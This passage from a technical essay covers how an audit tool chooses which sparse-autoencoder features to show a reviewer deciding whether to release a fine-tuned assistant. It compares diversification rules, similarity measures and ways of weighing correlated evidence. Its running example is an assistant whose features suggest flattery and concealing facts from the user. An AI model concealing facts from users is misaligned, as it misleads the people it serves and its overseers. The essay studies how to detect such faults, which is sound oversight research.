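where *R* is the list's overall relevance, with more weight on the top places, and *b* measures how much the user wants to avoid risk. The variance is higher when the relevance estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. This penalty is aimed at shared errors, whereas MMR's is aimed at similar content. It suits a reviewer whose relevance score may be overrating everything related to flattery.

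When *b* is zero, the rule reduces to the probability ranking principle, which is the basis of top-k. When *b* is negative, it favours documents that resemble one another. Wang and Zhu found that a positive *b* was best when the user wanted at least one or two relevant documents in the top ten, and a negative *b* was better when the user wanted many.

Variety also helped short lists more than long ones. On 20 topics with labelled subtopics, the best *b* was between 4 and 12 for lists of two to 15 documents, and about zero for lists of 20 or more. This supports showing varied items to a reviewer who can look at only a few, though the gains were modest. With one of the three relevance models tested, the top five documents covered 29.8% of the subtopics under plain ranking, 30.4% under MMR and 32.4% under the portfolio rule.

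### SP-LIME

Explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain models' decisions to people, took up the coverage approach in 2016. That year, *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. For a text classifier, LIME removes random words from a document, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The explanation is a short list of words with weights.

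One explanation says little about the model as a whole, and people won't read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore set a review budget *B* and developed SP-LIME to choose which explanations to show. It works as follows:

1. Run LIME on every document. Put the results in a matrix *W*, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry *Wᵢⱼ* is the size of word *j*'s weight in the explanation of document *i*, or zero if the word is not in the explanation.
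2. Give each word a global importance *Iⱼ*, the square root of the sum of its column.
3. Start with an empty selection *V*.
4. Find the document that would bring *V* to the highest coverage, and add it. Coverage is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one selected explanation:

   c(V, W, I) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over the words j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some document i in V

5. Repeat step 4 until *V* contains *B* documents.

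The matrix below is invented, but it leads to the same choices as the toy example in the paper. Each entry is 1 if the word appears in the explanation.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
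| Importance *I* | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Documents 2 and 3 both have the highest coverage, 3.41, and SP-LIME picks document 2. Document 3 would now add nothing, since the reader has already seen both of its words. Document 1 would add 1 to the coverage and document 5 would add 2, so SP-LIME picks document 5. With a budget of two documents, the reader sees every word except word 1. Coverage is submodular and monotone, so the 63% guarantee applies.

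The importance score favours faults that affect many predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that was meant to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts but relied on message-header words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Its column sum would be large, so SP-LIME would prioritise showing it. A fault that appears in one document in a thousand gets a small column sum. The square root reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. If all the weights are equal, a word in 100 explanations has ten times the importance of a word in one.

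SP-LIME chooses documents to show rather than features, but an auditor could adapt it by using transcripts as rows and SAE features as columns. The reviewer would then see each feature in context. SP-LIME treats a feature as fully covered if any selected row has an entry above zero for it. An SAE may have 100 or more active features on every token, so a single long transcript could appear to cover almost every feature. The auditor would need to limit the number of features in each row, as LIME does by limiting each explanation to a few words.

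### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Amir and Amir (2018) applied the idea to agents, programs that take a series of actions. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, picks a few short clips from simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man to help people judge how well an agent plays without watching hours of footage.

It decides what to show by measuring how much is at stake. The agent has an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s* of the game, which is the future reward it expects after taking that action. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst values:

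I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over the available actions a

The gap in reward between moves is large when a ghost is close behind, because turning the wrong way may end the game, and small in an empty corridor, where all the moves lead to similar rewards.

HIGHLIGHTS selects five clips, each 40 states long, from 50 simulated games. It replaces the least important state in its store whenever it finds a more important one, then waits 50 states before considering another so that clips don't overlap. But all five clips can still show narrow escapes from ghosts, recorded at different times.

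The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV differs only in that it compares a new state with the most similar stored state, and replaces that stored state if the new one is more important. Suppose the store holds two ghost escapes with importance 100 and 95, and a clip of Pac-Man eating a power pellet with importance 40. A new escape arrives with importance 98, and it most resembles the escape that scored 95. HIGHLIGHTS would discard the pellet clip, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV discards the escape that scored 95, so the viewer still sees two kinds of play.

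This rule has no λ to set, but the result can depend on the order in which items arrive. Suppose a tool used it to fill two places from the six candidates in the assistant example. If E and A arrived first, B would compete with A, lose by 0.85 to 0.90, and leave E in place. If A and B arrived first, E would have to beat one of them on relevance and would fail, so the reviewer would see two features about flattery. The rule doesn't remove repetition that is already in the store. This weakness is unnecessary in an audit tool that has all its candidates at the start.

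Amir and Amir also warn that the importance scores come from the agent. A badly trained agent may give dangerous states low scores, and the summary will then leave out the states a person would most want to see. A relevance score based on a model's own activations could have the same problem. Varied selections improved people's judgments in some tests of both SP-LIME and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but those tests used words and game clips, which are easier to compare than SAE features.

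### What makes two features similar

Any similarity penalty needs a measure of similarity, and measures for SAE features can disagree completely. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define measures based on direction, co-activation and effect on the model's output. Features can also be compared by their labels, but they leave this measure out of their analysis.

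Direction is the cheapest to compare. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes, a tool can calculate the cosine similarity of two directions from the SAE's weights without running the model. But the cosine does not show whether the features are active on the same tokens. Co-activation measures that:

ρ(j, k) = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] × E[zₖ²])

where *zⱼ* and *zₖ* are the strengths of the two features and E is the average over a body of text. It is 0 for features that are never active together and 1 for features whose strengths always rise and fall in proportion.

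Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither measure limits the other, so two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. The first case can occur with split features, such as those for commas and full stops. If a feature splits into four equal parts that keep its direction, each part has a co-activation of 0.5 with the original feature and 0 with the other parts. MMR would therefore treat the parts as repeats if it compared directions, but not if it used co-activation.

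*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the right way to measure redundancy is to compare features' directions, rather than the encoder weights that determine when features are active. Two features may have similar encoder weights only because training pushed both to be active rarely. This is a good reason to distrust encoder similarity, but it doesn't establish that features with similar directions mean the same thing to a reader.

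Direction is also an imperfect guide to what a feature does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE can learn a feature with the right direction that is almost never active, because only a few features can be active at once and others are selected instead. Across two SAEs, the correlation between how well a feature's direction matched its target and how specific the effect of removing it was 0.657, so direction accounted for less than half of the variation in specificity.

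Comparing effects on the output seems closer to what a reviewer cares about. The method is to remove each feature in turn, record how the output changes on each input, and compare the changes. If the output responds to activations in the same linear way on every input, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the result is a product:

effect similarity = ρ(j, k) × cos(Jvⱼ, Jvₖ)

where *Jvⱼ* is the change in output from a small step along feature *j*'s direction. Effect similarity therefore can't exceed co-activation in size. Two features that cause flattery on different prompts have an effect similarity of zero, even if they change the output in exactly the same way. For choosing what to show a reviewer, the second factor may be more useful on its own, since it can reveal that both features push the model towards flattery.

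Comparing features by their labels is closest to comparing what the reviewer reads, and a language model can easily recognise that "commas" and "full stops" are related. But any mistake in the labels affects the comparison. Vague labels may make different features look alike, and a single feature may be described in two ways that seem unrelated.

One feature can also be broader than another, which a single similarity number doesn't show. Suvorikova and colleagues matched the features of two separately trained SAEs by their activations on stories about families. In each SAE, one feature responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first feature's activity was matched to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second feature's activity. A reviewer who had read about the second might therefore learn little from the first, but the reverse may not be true. MMR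 normally uses the same similarity in both directions, so it would miss this difference.

Any measure that uses activations depends on the choice of text. In a very small story-writing model, disagreement between SAEs trained from different starting points was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. Three larger models showed no clear difference in a test with ten SAEs each. The effect may often be small, but an auditor worried about deception should still measure co-activation on conversations where deception could occur.

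A tool that wrongly treats two features as similar may hide the critical one, which is worse than wasting a place on the list by missing a real similarity. This is a reason to penalize a feature only when it is repetitive by more than one measure, for example by using the smaller of its direction and label similarities. In the assistant example, the similarity of 0.9 between D (deception in fiction) and E (concealing facts from the user) could come from their labels alone. If their directions were far apart, the smaller number would be low and E would no longer be penalized for resembling D.

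## Covering the questions the reviewer still has

A varied selection is not always useful. In the assistant example, MMR can give one of three places to F (legal boilerplate) because F is unlike the features already picked, even though nobody was worried about it. MMR's penalty compares features only with one another, not with what the reviewer needs to find out.

The alternative is to start from the reviewer's questions. A good selection would then cover the concerns that could change the decision and add to what this reviewer already knows. Wu and colleagues distinguish extrinsic diversity, which deals with uncertainty about what a searcher wants, from intrinsic diversity, which avoids repetition once this is clear. A searcher's aim can be uncertain even when the query has only one meaning. Someone who searches for "BioNTech, Pfizer vaccine" may be a patient asking about its effects, a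 doctor asking about its ingredients or an entrepreneur asking about the company. MMR mainly avoids repetition, but a release review also has to deal with uncertainty, because nobody knows in advance which fault the model has.

### IA-Select

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to maximize the chance that an average user finds at least one useful result in the top k. Chen and Karger had a similar goal, but Agrawal and colleagues' rule, IA-Select (IA stands for "intent-aware"), starts from an explicit list of the things a searcher might mean. Capannini, Perego and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results*, give the formula. With concerns in place of search intents, it is

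P(S) = Σ w(c) × [1 − Π (1 − u(i, c))], with the sum over the concerns c and the product over the features i in S

The usefulness *u*(*i*, *c*) is the probability that the reviewer learns what they need to know about concern *c* from feature *i*, so 1 − *u*(*i*, *c*) is the probability that they don't. If the features fail independently, the product of these failure probabilities over the set is the probability that no feature helps, and 1 minus that product is the probability that at least one does. The weight *w*(*c*) is the probability that *c* is the concern that matters, and the weights add up to 1.

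A tool can build the set greedily. At each step it adds the feature with the largest gain:

gain(i) = Σ w(c) × u(i, c) × Π (1 − u(j, c)), with the product over the features j already picked

The product is the share of the concern that is still open. If the first feature has a usefulness of 0.9 for flattery, 10% of that concern is still open, and a second feature about flattery can cover at most that 10%. Gains are never negative and shrink as the set grows, so the 63% guarantee for greedy search applies.

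Unlike MMR, IA-Select never compares two features, so it doesn't need a similarity measure and can account for repetition that such measures miss. For example, showing one of two split features lowers the gain from the other, because both are useful for the same concern. A feature that has no bearing on any concern adds nothing, however different it is from the rest of the list. However, someone has to supply the concerns, their weights and a usefulness score for each feature.

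### xQuAD

Santos and colleagues' xQuAD adds an ordinary relevance score to the same idea:

score(i) = λ × rel(i) + (1 − λ) × gain(i)

The first term is the feature's relevance to the review as a whole, and the second is its gain as defined above. At λ = 1 the rule is top-k ranking, and at λ = 0 it is IA-Select. (Capannini and colleagues attach λ to the second term instead, so their 0.3 is 0.7 here.) The formula looks like MMR's, but its second term rewards addressing an open concern instead of penalizing similarity.

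Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this reward. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, they used game theory to study what happens when publishers rewrite their pages to rank higher. They represented pages and the possible aspects of a query as points in space, with a page more useful for the aspects closer to it. If the aspects are spread symmetrically around a centre, each publisher's best strategy under xQuAD is to publish a page at that centre, whatever the others do, so the list ends up with identical pages even though xQuAD is meant to produce variety.

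Suppose, for example, that a query has two equally likely aspects, at 0 and 1 on a line, and a page's usefulness for an aspect is 1 minus the squared distance between them. A page at 0.5 has a usefulness of 0.75 for both aspects, so once the system has picked it, a quarter of each aspect is still uncovered. A copy of that page would gain 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. A page at 0, which is perfect for one aspect and useless for the other, would gain only 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, so the system would pick the copy.

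The same arithmetic applies to SAE features, even though they don't adapt to get onto a reviewer's list. A vague feature labelled "problematic answers" might be moderately useful for every concern, and a near-copy of it could then rank above a precise feature about one of them. The assumption that features succeed or fail independently causes this, because it gives the copy a fresh chance to succeed where the original failed. Reinman and colleagues point out that a reasonable user gains nothing from a second identical page.

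Reinman and colleagues also studied xMMR, a version of MMR that compares pages by how useful they are for each aspect and gives an exact copy no credit for novelty. With two publishers, xMMR always has a stable outcome in which the pages differ. With three, there may be no stable outcome, and the publishers may keep rewriting their pages. Reinman and colleagues solve this by ranking pages directly by their benefit to the user, which guarantees a stable outcome. But when they measured benefit by coverage, the identical pages remained in the symmetric case. That version has the same formula as IA-Select's gain, so IA-Select has the same weakness. An audit tool that uses either rule should first remove near-copies from the pool.

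### The example with a list of concerns

Suppose the reviewer of the fine-tuned assistant gives excess agreement a weight of 0.5, dishonesty 0.4 and everything else 0.1. Each feature is useful for only one concern. Feature D's usefulness for dishonesty is 0.20, because writing about characters who lie is weak evidence that the assistant itself lies. The table shows each feature's gain at each step.

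| Feature | Concern | Usefulness | First pick | After A | After A, E | After A, E, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Flattery | Agreement | 0.90 | **0.450** | | | |
| B: Praise of the user's work | Agreement | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.043 | **0.043** | |
| C: Agreeing with opinions | Agreement | 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| E: Concealing facts from the user | Dishonesty | 0.75 | 0.300 | **0.300** | | |
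| D: Deception in fiction | Dishonesty | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| F: Legal boilerplate | Other | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | **0.040** |
| G: Date formats | Other | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

IA-Select picks A, E, B and F, in that order. Even with a budget of only two, the reviewer sees E and stops the release, without anyone having to remove D from the pool first. The third pick, B, narrowly beats F even though it largely repeats A. This illustrates an objection by Capannini and colleagues that a dominant intent can take several places at the expense of others. They propose covering each intent in proportion to its weight, which in a list of ten would give five places to excess agreement, four to dishonesty and one to everything else.

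The good result depends on the tool telling D and E apart. If the tool gave both a usefulness of 0.75, IA-Select would pick A and then both D and E, because the first of the two would leave a quarter of the concern open. If the tool confused them, giving D 0.75 and E 0.20, E would not appear in the first four picks.

Now suppose nobody thought to list dishonesty as a concern. The weights are 0.8 for excess agreement and 0.2 for everything else, and D and E are useful for neither. IA-Select picks A, F, B and G, and the reviewer approves the release. E's gain is always zero, so it would come last however many features IA-Select picked. This selection scores 0.91, while the one made with dishonesty on the list scores 0.83. The worse selection scores higher because the score only measures how well a selection covers the listed concerns, and a shorter list is easier to cover.

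xQuAD is less vulnerable to a missing concern because its relevance term doesn't depend on the list. With λ = 0.5 and dishonesty missing, it picks A, B, D and E, as top-k does, so a reviewer with a budget of four would still see E.

### Who writes the list and sets the weights

For search, Capannini and colleagues take the list and the weights from a log of past queries, in which people who searched for "leopard" went on to search for "leopard mac OS X", "leopard tank" or "leopard pictures". Their method keeps the more popular refinements and weights each by its share of their total searches. If the three refinements had 60, 30 and 10 searches, their weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Capannini and colleagues acknowledge that a log can't contain every meaning, but they expect a large one to contain the most popular. That assumption is sensible for search, but a new model has no log of its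 past faults, and the concern that matters may be rare.

The same method estimates a page's usefulness by running each refined query and measuring how similar the page is to the results, giving the top results more weight. An auditor could similarly search the feature labels for "dishonesty" and score each candidate by its similarity to the best matches. But "deception in fiction" might then score as highly as "concealing facts from the user", so the auditor would still have to check the scores.

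For most audits, people will have to write the list, and they are likely to leave things out. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people which words matter when judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Some participants wrote down words from ten sample reviews, while others marked which of an AI system's highlighted words they agreed with. The first group named an average of 11 different words, and the second approved 52. The first group mostly named positive words, though they surely knew that reviews can be negative. None of their ten most common words indicated a negative review, whereas the second group's included "annoying", "waste" and "worst".

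This suggests that a reviewer should correct a draft list of concerns rather than write one from scratch. The draft could come from the developer's safety policy, faults found in earlier models or a language model. Several people with different backgrounds should add to it, because a reviewer who only accepts or rejects suggestions can't add a concern that the draft omits. The developer shouldn't decide the final list alone, since leaving out an awkward concern would make the selection of features look better.

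Weights should reflect how much harm each fault would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance of excess agreement, which would do one unit of harm, a 4% chance of dishonesty, which would do ten, and a 10% chance of some other fault, which would do one. Multiplying probability by harm gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weights in the example. With weights based on probability alone, dishonesty would get about 0.06, and IA-Select would pick A, B, F and E in that order, so a reviewer with a budget of three would miss the critical feature. An auditor could also reserve places for severe concerns, whatever their weights.

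But the exact weight often matters less than whether the concern is on the list at all. If dishonesty had a weight of only 0.1, with 0.75 for excess agreement and 0.15 for everything else, E would still be the second pick, because A already covers so much of excess agreement that covering even a minor new concern adds more.

A catch-all entry such as "other" helps only if the tool can sensibly decide what belongs in it. In the example, "other" gave places to legal boilerplate and date formats. If the tool had given E a usefulness of 0.75 for "other" when dishonesty was missing, E would have been the second pick, with a gain of 0.15. The auditor could define the entry as "anything that might worry a reviewer" and have a language model score each label against that definition. This would catch an unlisted concern if the label showed clearly that it was worrying.

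### What the reviewer already knows

Even a complete list of concerns doesn't show what a feature would add for a particular reviewer. In the example, every rule picks A first, but A adds nothing for a reviewer who already expects some flattery.

Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI have developed a way to measure this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the added value of a piece of information *V* for someone who already makes decisions *D* as

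added value = R(D and V) − R(D)

Here *R* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the items in brackets. The person's decisions stand in for what the person knows, on the reasoning that any information people use must affect their decisions. If someone already takes an umbrella whenever it is cloudy, telling them about the clouds adds little. Information can therefore add little value either because it is irrelevant or because the person has already used it.

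Guo and colleagues tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from an AI model. They relabeled two of the six facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The models were about equally accurate, but the first could add more to what people already knew. Some participants also saw how much each fact had affected the model's estimate, and some of these saw highlights on the facts that gave the model information people lacked.

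With the model that had more to add, people's errors fell by 6.9 percentage points when they saw an explanation with highlights, 5.9 when they saw the same explanation without highlights, and 6.0 when they saw no explanation. With the other model, errors fell by only 5.3 points when people saw highlights. So pointing out what people don't know can help if the model has something to add. But the gain was about one percentage point, even though Guo and colleagues had deliberately created the gap in people's knowledge and could measure it beforehand from other people's guesses and the true prices.

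In their second example, detecting faked videos, such a measure found a specific gap. A flickering face was a clue that could have improved people's judgments more than the AI model's predictions, so people were making less use of it. An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), suggests designing explanations around such signals, which the AI model uses and people don't. In an audit, the equivalent would be a feature that influences the assistant's answers but that the reviewer has not considered.

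A more accurate relevance score may not help cover the reviewer's remaining questions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) observes that an AI system can improve on its own task by getting better at things its user already knows, which adds little to the user's decisions. Similarly, a new score could rank features about flattery perfectly, and this reviewer could still learn nothing new from it.

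A more basic reason to consider the reader is that a selection of features is useful only because real reviewers can't make full use of the raw activations, and different reviewers will miss different things. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the model's inputs and prediction, because it is calculated from them. SAE features are likewise calculated from activations, so a reviewer who could make full use of the activations wouldn't need them.

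Another approach is to train a model to find what is missing. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to read a text and report only the findings that add to an existing recommendation. In one task, the recommendation is an image model's estimate of the risk of heart trouble, and the text is a radiologist's report. The training works as follows:

1. A language model lists the findings that appear in the reports, such as an enlarged heart, and marks which reports contain each one.
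2. A statistical model estimates how likely heart trouble is, given the findings and the existing recommendation.
3. For each patient, the method looks for the smallest set of findings that would most improve the decision. If no set improves it by more than a minimum amount, the correct answer is an empty list.
4. The language model learns to produce these sets, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards findings that improve the decision.

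*ComplLLM* reports that its method recovered missing information that the researchers had planted and improved people's decisions in a controlled study. A similar audit tool could leave out everything the reviewer already knows, and show nothing if there was nothing to add. But the method needs many past cases with known outcomes. It also discards rare findings because their effects are hard to estimate, a serious drawback if the critical feature concerns a rare fault.

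Filling gaps can also leave a reviewer with a set of unconnected facts. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes that a second explanation should not repeat the first but should share enough context for the reader to connect the two. By this standard, a reviewer who doesn't know what "concealing facts" looks like in this assistant might need some familiar context alongside E.

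### Selective explanations

Lai and colleagues collected people's judgments about words to tailor explanations to those people. In their framework, people first give their views on a small sample of cases, and a simple model then predicts which parts of each new explanation they would want to see. The selection can favour reasons that the reader considers important (relevance), reasons that would surprise the reader (abnormality), or reasons that someone could act on (changeability).

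In one study of selection for relevance, participants judged 20 film reviews with help from an AI model that was wrong on half of them. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each review, and the selective version greyed out words the reader would probably consider irrelevant.

The first study had 118 participants and based the selection on each person's own views. People felt that they understood the model better, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews, and most of the mistakes were on two of them. The second study had 161 participants and based the selection on the majority views of people from the first. When participants saw randomly chosen reviews, the selective version raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%, and people accepted 31.5% of the model's wrong answers instead of 44.4%. When the study reused the original 20 reviews, the selective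 version brought no significant improvement.

Lai and colleagues offer an explanation that should concern auditors. When the model was wrong, 35.9% of the highlighted words supported the correct answer. Turning the irrelevant words grey raised this to 43.5% of those still highlighted. The selection apparently helped people judge the reviews by hiding some of the model's bad reasons. The words people most often considered irrelevant included "this", "movie" and "cast". People can safely ignore these words when deciding whether a review is positive, but they need to see that the model relies on them when deciding whether it is reliable.

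Lai and colleagues recognise this tension. They turned words grey instead of removing them so that readers could still see what had influenced the model. For debugging, they suggest selecting for abnormality, by asking engineers which features the model should not base its decisions on. A reviewer who can look at only a few features has no time for greyed-out ones, so the tool's designer must choose between showing what the reviewer considers relevant and what would surprise them. For a release review, surprise is usually the better choice, provided that the surprising features also bear on a concern, which a feature for date formats might not.

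### How the reviewer generalises

A selection also has to suit the way its reader draws conclusions from examples. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied people who saw a few of an agent's actions and had to predict others. A reader can do this by finding a similar situation among the examples and assuming that the agent will do the same thing again (imitation learning), or by working out the agent's goal and then how it would pursue it (inverse reinforcement learning). For each method, Lage and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks the examples from which a reader using that method could best predict the agent's other actions.

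They tested both kinds of summary on 147 people. In a simulation of HIV treatment, with the disease and drugs disguised, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases. Those who saw examples chosen for this approach correctly predicted 45% of the agent's actions, compared with 33% for those who saw examples chosen for working out goals. Guessing would have given 25%. In a simple game on a grid, the two kinds of summary led to almost the same accuracy, 38% and 37%. Some players worked out the goal and others looked for similar squares, so neither summary suited everyone.

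Matching the selection to the reader can therefore make a clear difference, but only if the tool's designer knows how the reader thinks. Simulated readers in the same study each followed one approach exactly, and they predicted 67% to 100% of the actions when the summary matched that approach. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on similar cases when a subject is unfamiliar. If this is also true of features, a reviewer new to interpretability may learn that the assistant conceals facts about prices without suspecting that it also conceals facts about safety. That reviewer might need an example of each, while a reviewer who thinks in terms of goals might need only one.

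### Showing only what has changed

It is sometimes easy to tell what a reviewer knows: if they have already approved one version of a model, the new information is how the next version differs. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) developed DISAGREEMENTS, a method for comparing two agents. They argue that HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises each agent separately, may show the same critical moments for both, because two competent agents often make the same choice when the stakes are high.

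DISAGREEMENTS lets one agent play while asking the other what it would do at each step. When the two differ, the second agent plays on separately for a few steps, then returns to the point where they parted and follows the first agent again. The agents then swap roles. The importance of a disagreement depends on where each choice leads:

importance = |V(end of first agent's path) − V(end of second agent's path)|

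Here *V* is the sum of the two agents' own estimates of how good a situation is, once both are on the same scale. A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or the right scores low if both cars end up in the same place. The method shows the five most important disagreements and limits how much they may overlap.

Seventy-four people tried to identify the better agent in each of three pairs of Frogger players. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. In a second study, 45 people compared the habits of simulated drivers. Seeing disagreements gave a significant advantage for one pair of drivers, largely because one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show a driver only in the bottom lane. The method is therefore well supported for deciding which agent is better, but less so for describing how two agents differ.

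An auditor could apply the same idea to a fine-tuned assistant by choosing features whose activity differs between the original and the new version, and ranking them by how much the difference changes the answers. This would remove A from the list if the original model was just as flattering. But a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If both agents in Frogger jump in front of the same car, DISAGREEMENTS won't show it. And if the original assistant already concealed facts and its reviewer missed this, a list of changes would leave E out again.

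### When tailoring hides a surprise

More generally, a tool can detect what a reviewer believes, but not whether the belief is true. Suppose the reviewer of the fine-tuned assistant is convinced by the developer's report that the assistant is honest. A tool that leaves out whatever the reviewer considers settled would leave out E, and it would leave out more as the reviewer became more confident. Guo and colleagues could separate knowledge from mistaken belief in their house-price study because they knew the true prices, but an auditor deciding whether to release a model has no equivalent.

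The reviewer could reduce this risk by marking each concern as present, absent or uncertain before seeing any features. The tool could then favour features that seem to contradict these predictions. A reviewer who predicted that the assistant does not conceal facts would be shown E, while one who predicted flattery would not need to see A. Some contradictions would come from mistakes in the labels, so the reviewer would have to check them. The predictions would also cover only the concerns that somebody had thought to ask about.

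## Showing several features that support one another

A feature that contradicts a reviewer's prediction may reveal a fault, or it may only have a bad label. To tell which, the reviewer could look at another feature about the same concern, but selection rules that favour variety make this harder. For example, once MMR has picked a feature about concealing facts, it penalizes similar features, including one that might confirm the first.

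### Why one feature may not be enough

Labels are one source of error. In Paulo and Belrose's test, people picked the wrong passage about a third of the time. The SAE is another, because small differences can decide whether a feature is active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five pairs of SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features active on each token. Each pair covered two neighbouring layers of a small language model. Switching off one feature in the earlier layer changed which features were active in the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Weakening it by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. A feature that just misses the cutoff has a strength of zero, the same as an irrelevant one. A reviewer looking at a single output may therefore see or miss a feature because of a slight change elsewhere in the model.

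Good results on standard tests don't remove this doubt. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. Some SAEs trained on less data had better automated interpretability scores than the larger run, although few of their features had a strict match in it.

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the assistant conceals facts. Each feature about concealment signals correctly with probability 0.7, whether or not the concern is real. It therefore points to concealment 70% of the time if the assistant conceals facts and 30% of the time if it does not. If the features make their mistakes independently, each signal multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after *k* signals they are

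odds = (1/9) × (7/3)ᵏ

One signal raises the probability to 0.21, two raise it to 0.38 and three raise it to 0.59.

The extra signals matter only if they change the decision. A reviewer who stops a release when a fault is more likely than not would need all three. A reviewer who considers releasing a faulty model four times as bad as delaying a good one should stop at any probability above 0.2, so one signal is enough. Likewise, in the assistant example, E (concealing facts from the user) is enough reason on its own to stop the release.

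The calculation changes completely if the three features share a labelling error. Perhaps the language model that wrote the labels took lies told by fictional characters for lies told by the assistant. The three signals are then right or wrong together, and the probability stays at 0.21. A reviewer will rarely know whether this has happened, but even a small chance of it removes much of the support:

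| Chance that the three features are right or wrong together | Probability of concealment after three signals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.21 |

The chance that all the features give a false signal falls quickly as independent features are added, reaching 2.7% with three. A 10% chance of a shared error doubles that to 5.4%.

A tool that examines many features can also find several that support one another by chance. If it examines 20 independent features about concealment, there is a 96% chance that at least three will give a false signal when the assistant conceals nothing. Finding three signals among the 20 therefore leaves the probability of concealment at about 0.10. The tool should report how many related features it examined and how many gave no signal, because a missing signal is evidence against concealment. If two features signal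 concealment and a third does not, the probability is 0.21, the same as after one signal.

### Which features count as separate evidence

Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose variables for a classifier. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example in which two measurements that seem redundant work better together. On each measurement, one group is centred at −1 and the other at +1, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses one measurement and divides the groups at zero misclassifies about 16% of cases. Averaging the two measurements keeps the centres the same but divides the noise by √2, which reduces the error rate to about 8%. With *n* such measurements, averaging divides the noise by √n.

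If the two measurements are perfectly correlated within each group, the second adds nothing. Between these extremes, when the errors have a correlation of *r*, the number of independent measurements that *n* correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than two. Errors can also cancel out. In an example from Guyon and Elisseeff, one measurement tends to be too high when the other is too low, so the pair separates the groups better than two independent measurements would.

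These correlations are between errors, which the usual similarity measures for features don't capture. Two sound features about deception should often be active together because they detect the same thing, but so will two copies of one bad feature. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can check whether the features make mistakes on the same texts. This requires texts where the truth is known, such as conversations in which a test model followed instructions to conceal facts. Similarly, one participant in the user study in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) wanted to find groups of related features and see when they did and did not activate together.

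*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested several coffee-related features on different categories of phrases. If a broad coffee feature had split into specialised ones, each should have responded most to its own category, but all of them were active on every category, with no clear specialisation. A reviewer who saw five such features might count them as five pieces of evidence supporting one another when there was little more than one.

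The risk may be greatest for features that dominate a model's activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest shares of total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. A list ranked by activation could therefore start with several unreliable features that seem to support one another.

Finding a feature again in other training runs also supports it. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated how often each feature had a close match in 95 other runs. Features that appeared in nearly every run were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect interpretability score as those that appeared in almost none. Labels for unstable features were also more likely to describe fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of labels for stable features. A tool could show the match rate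 next to each feature without using another place on the list. But a high rate confirms only that the direction recurs, because every run could lead to the same mistaken label.

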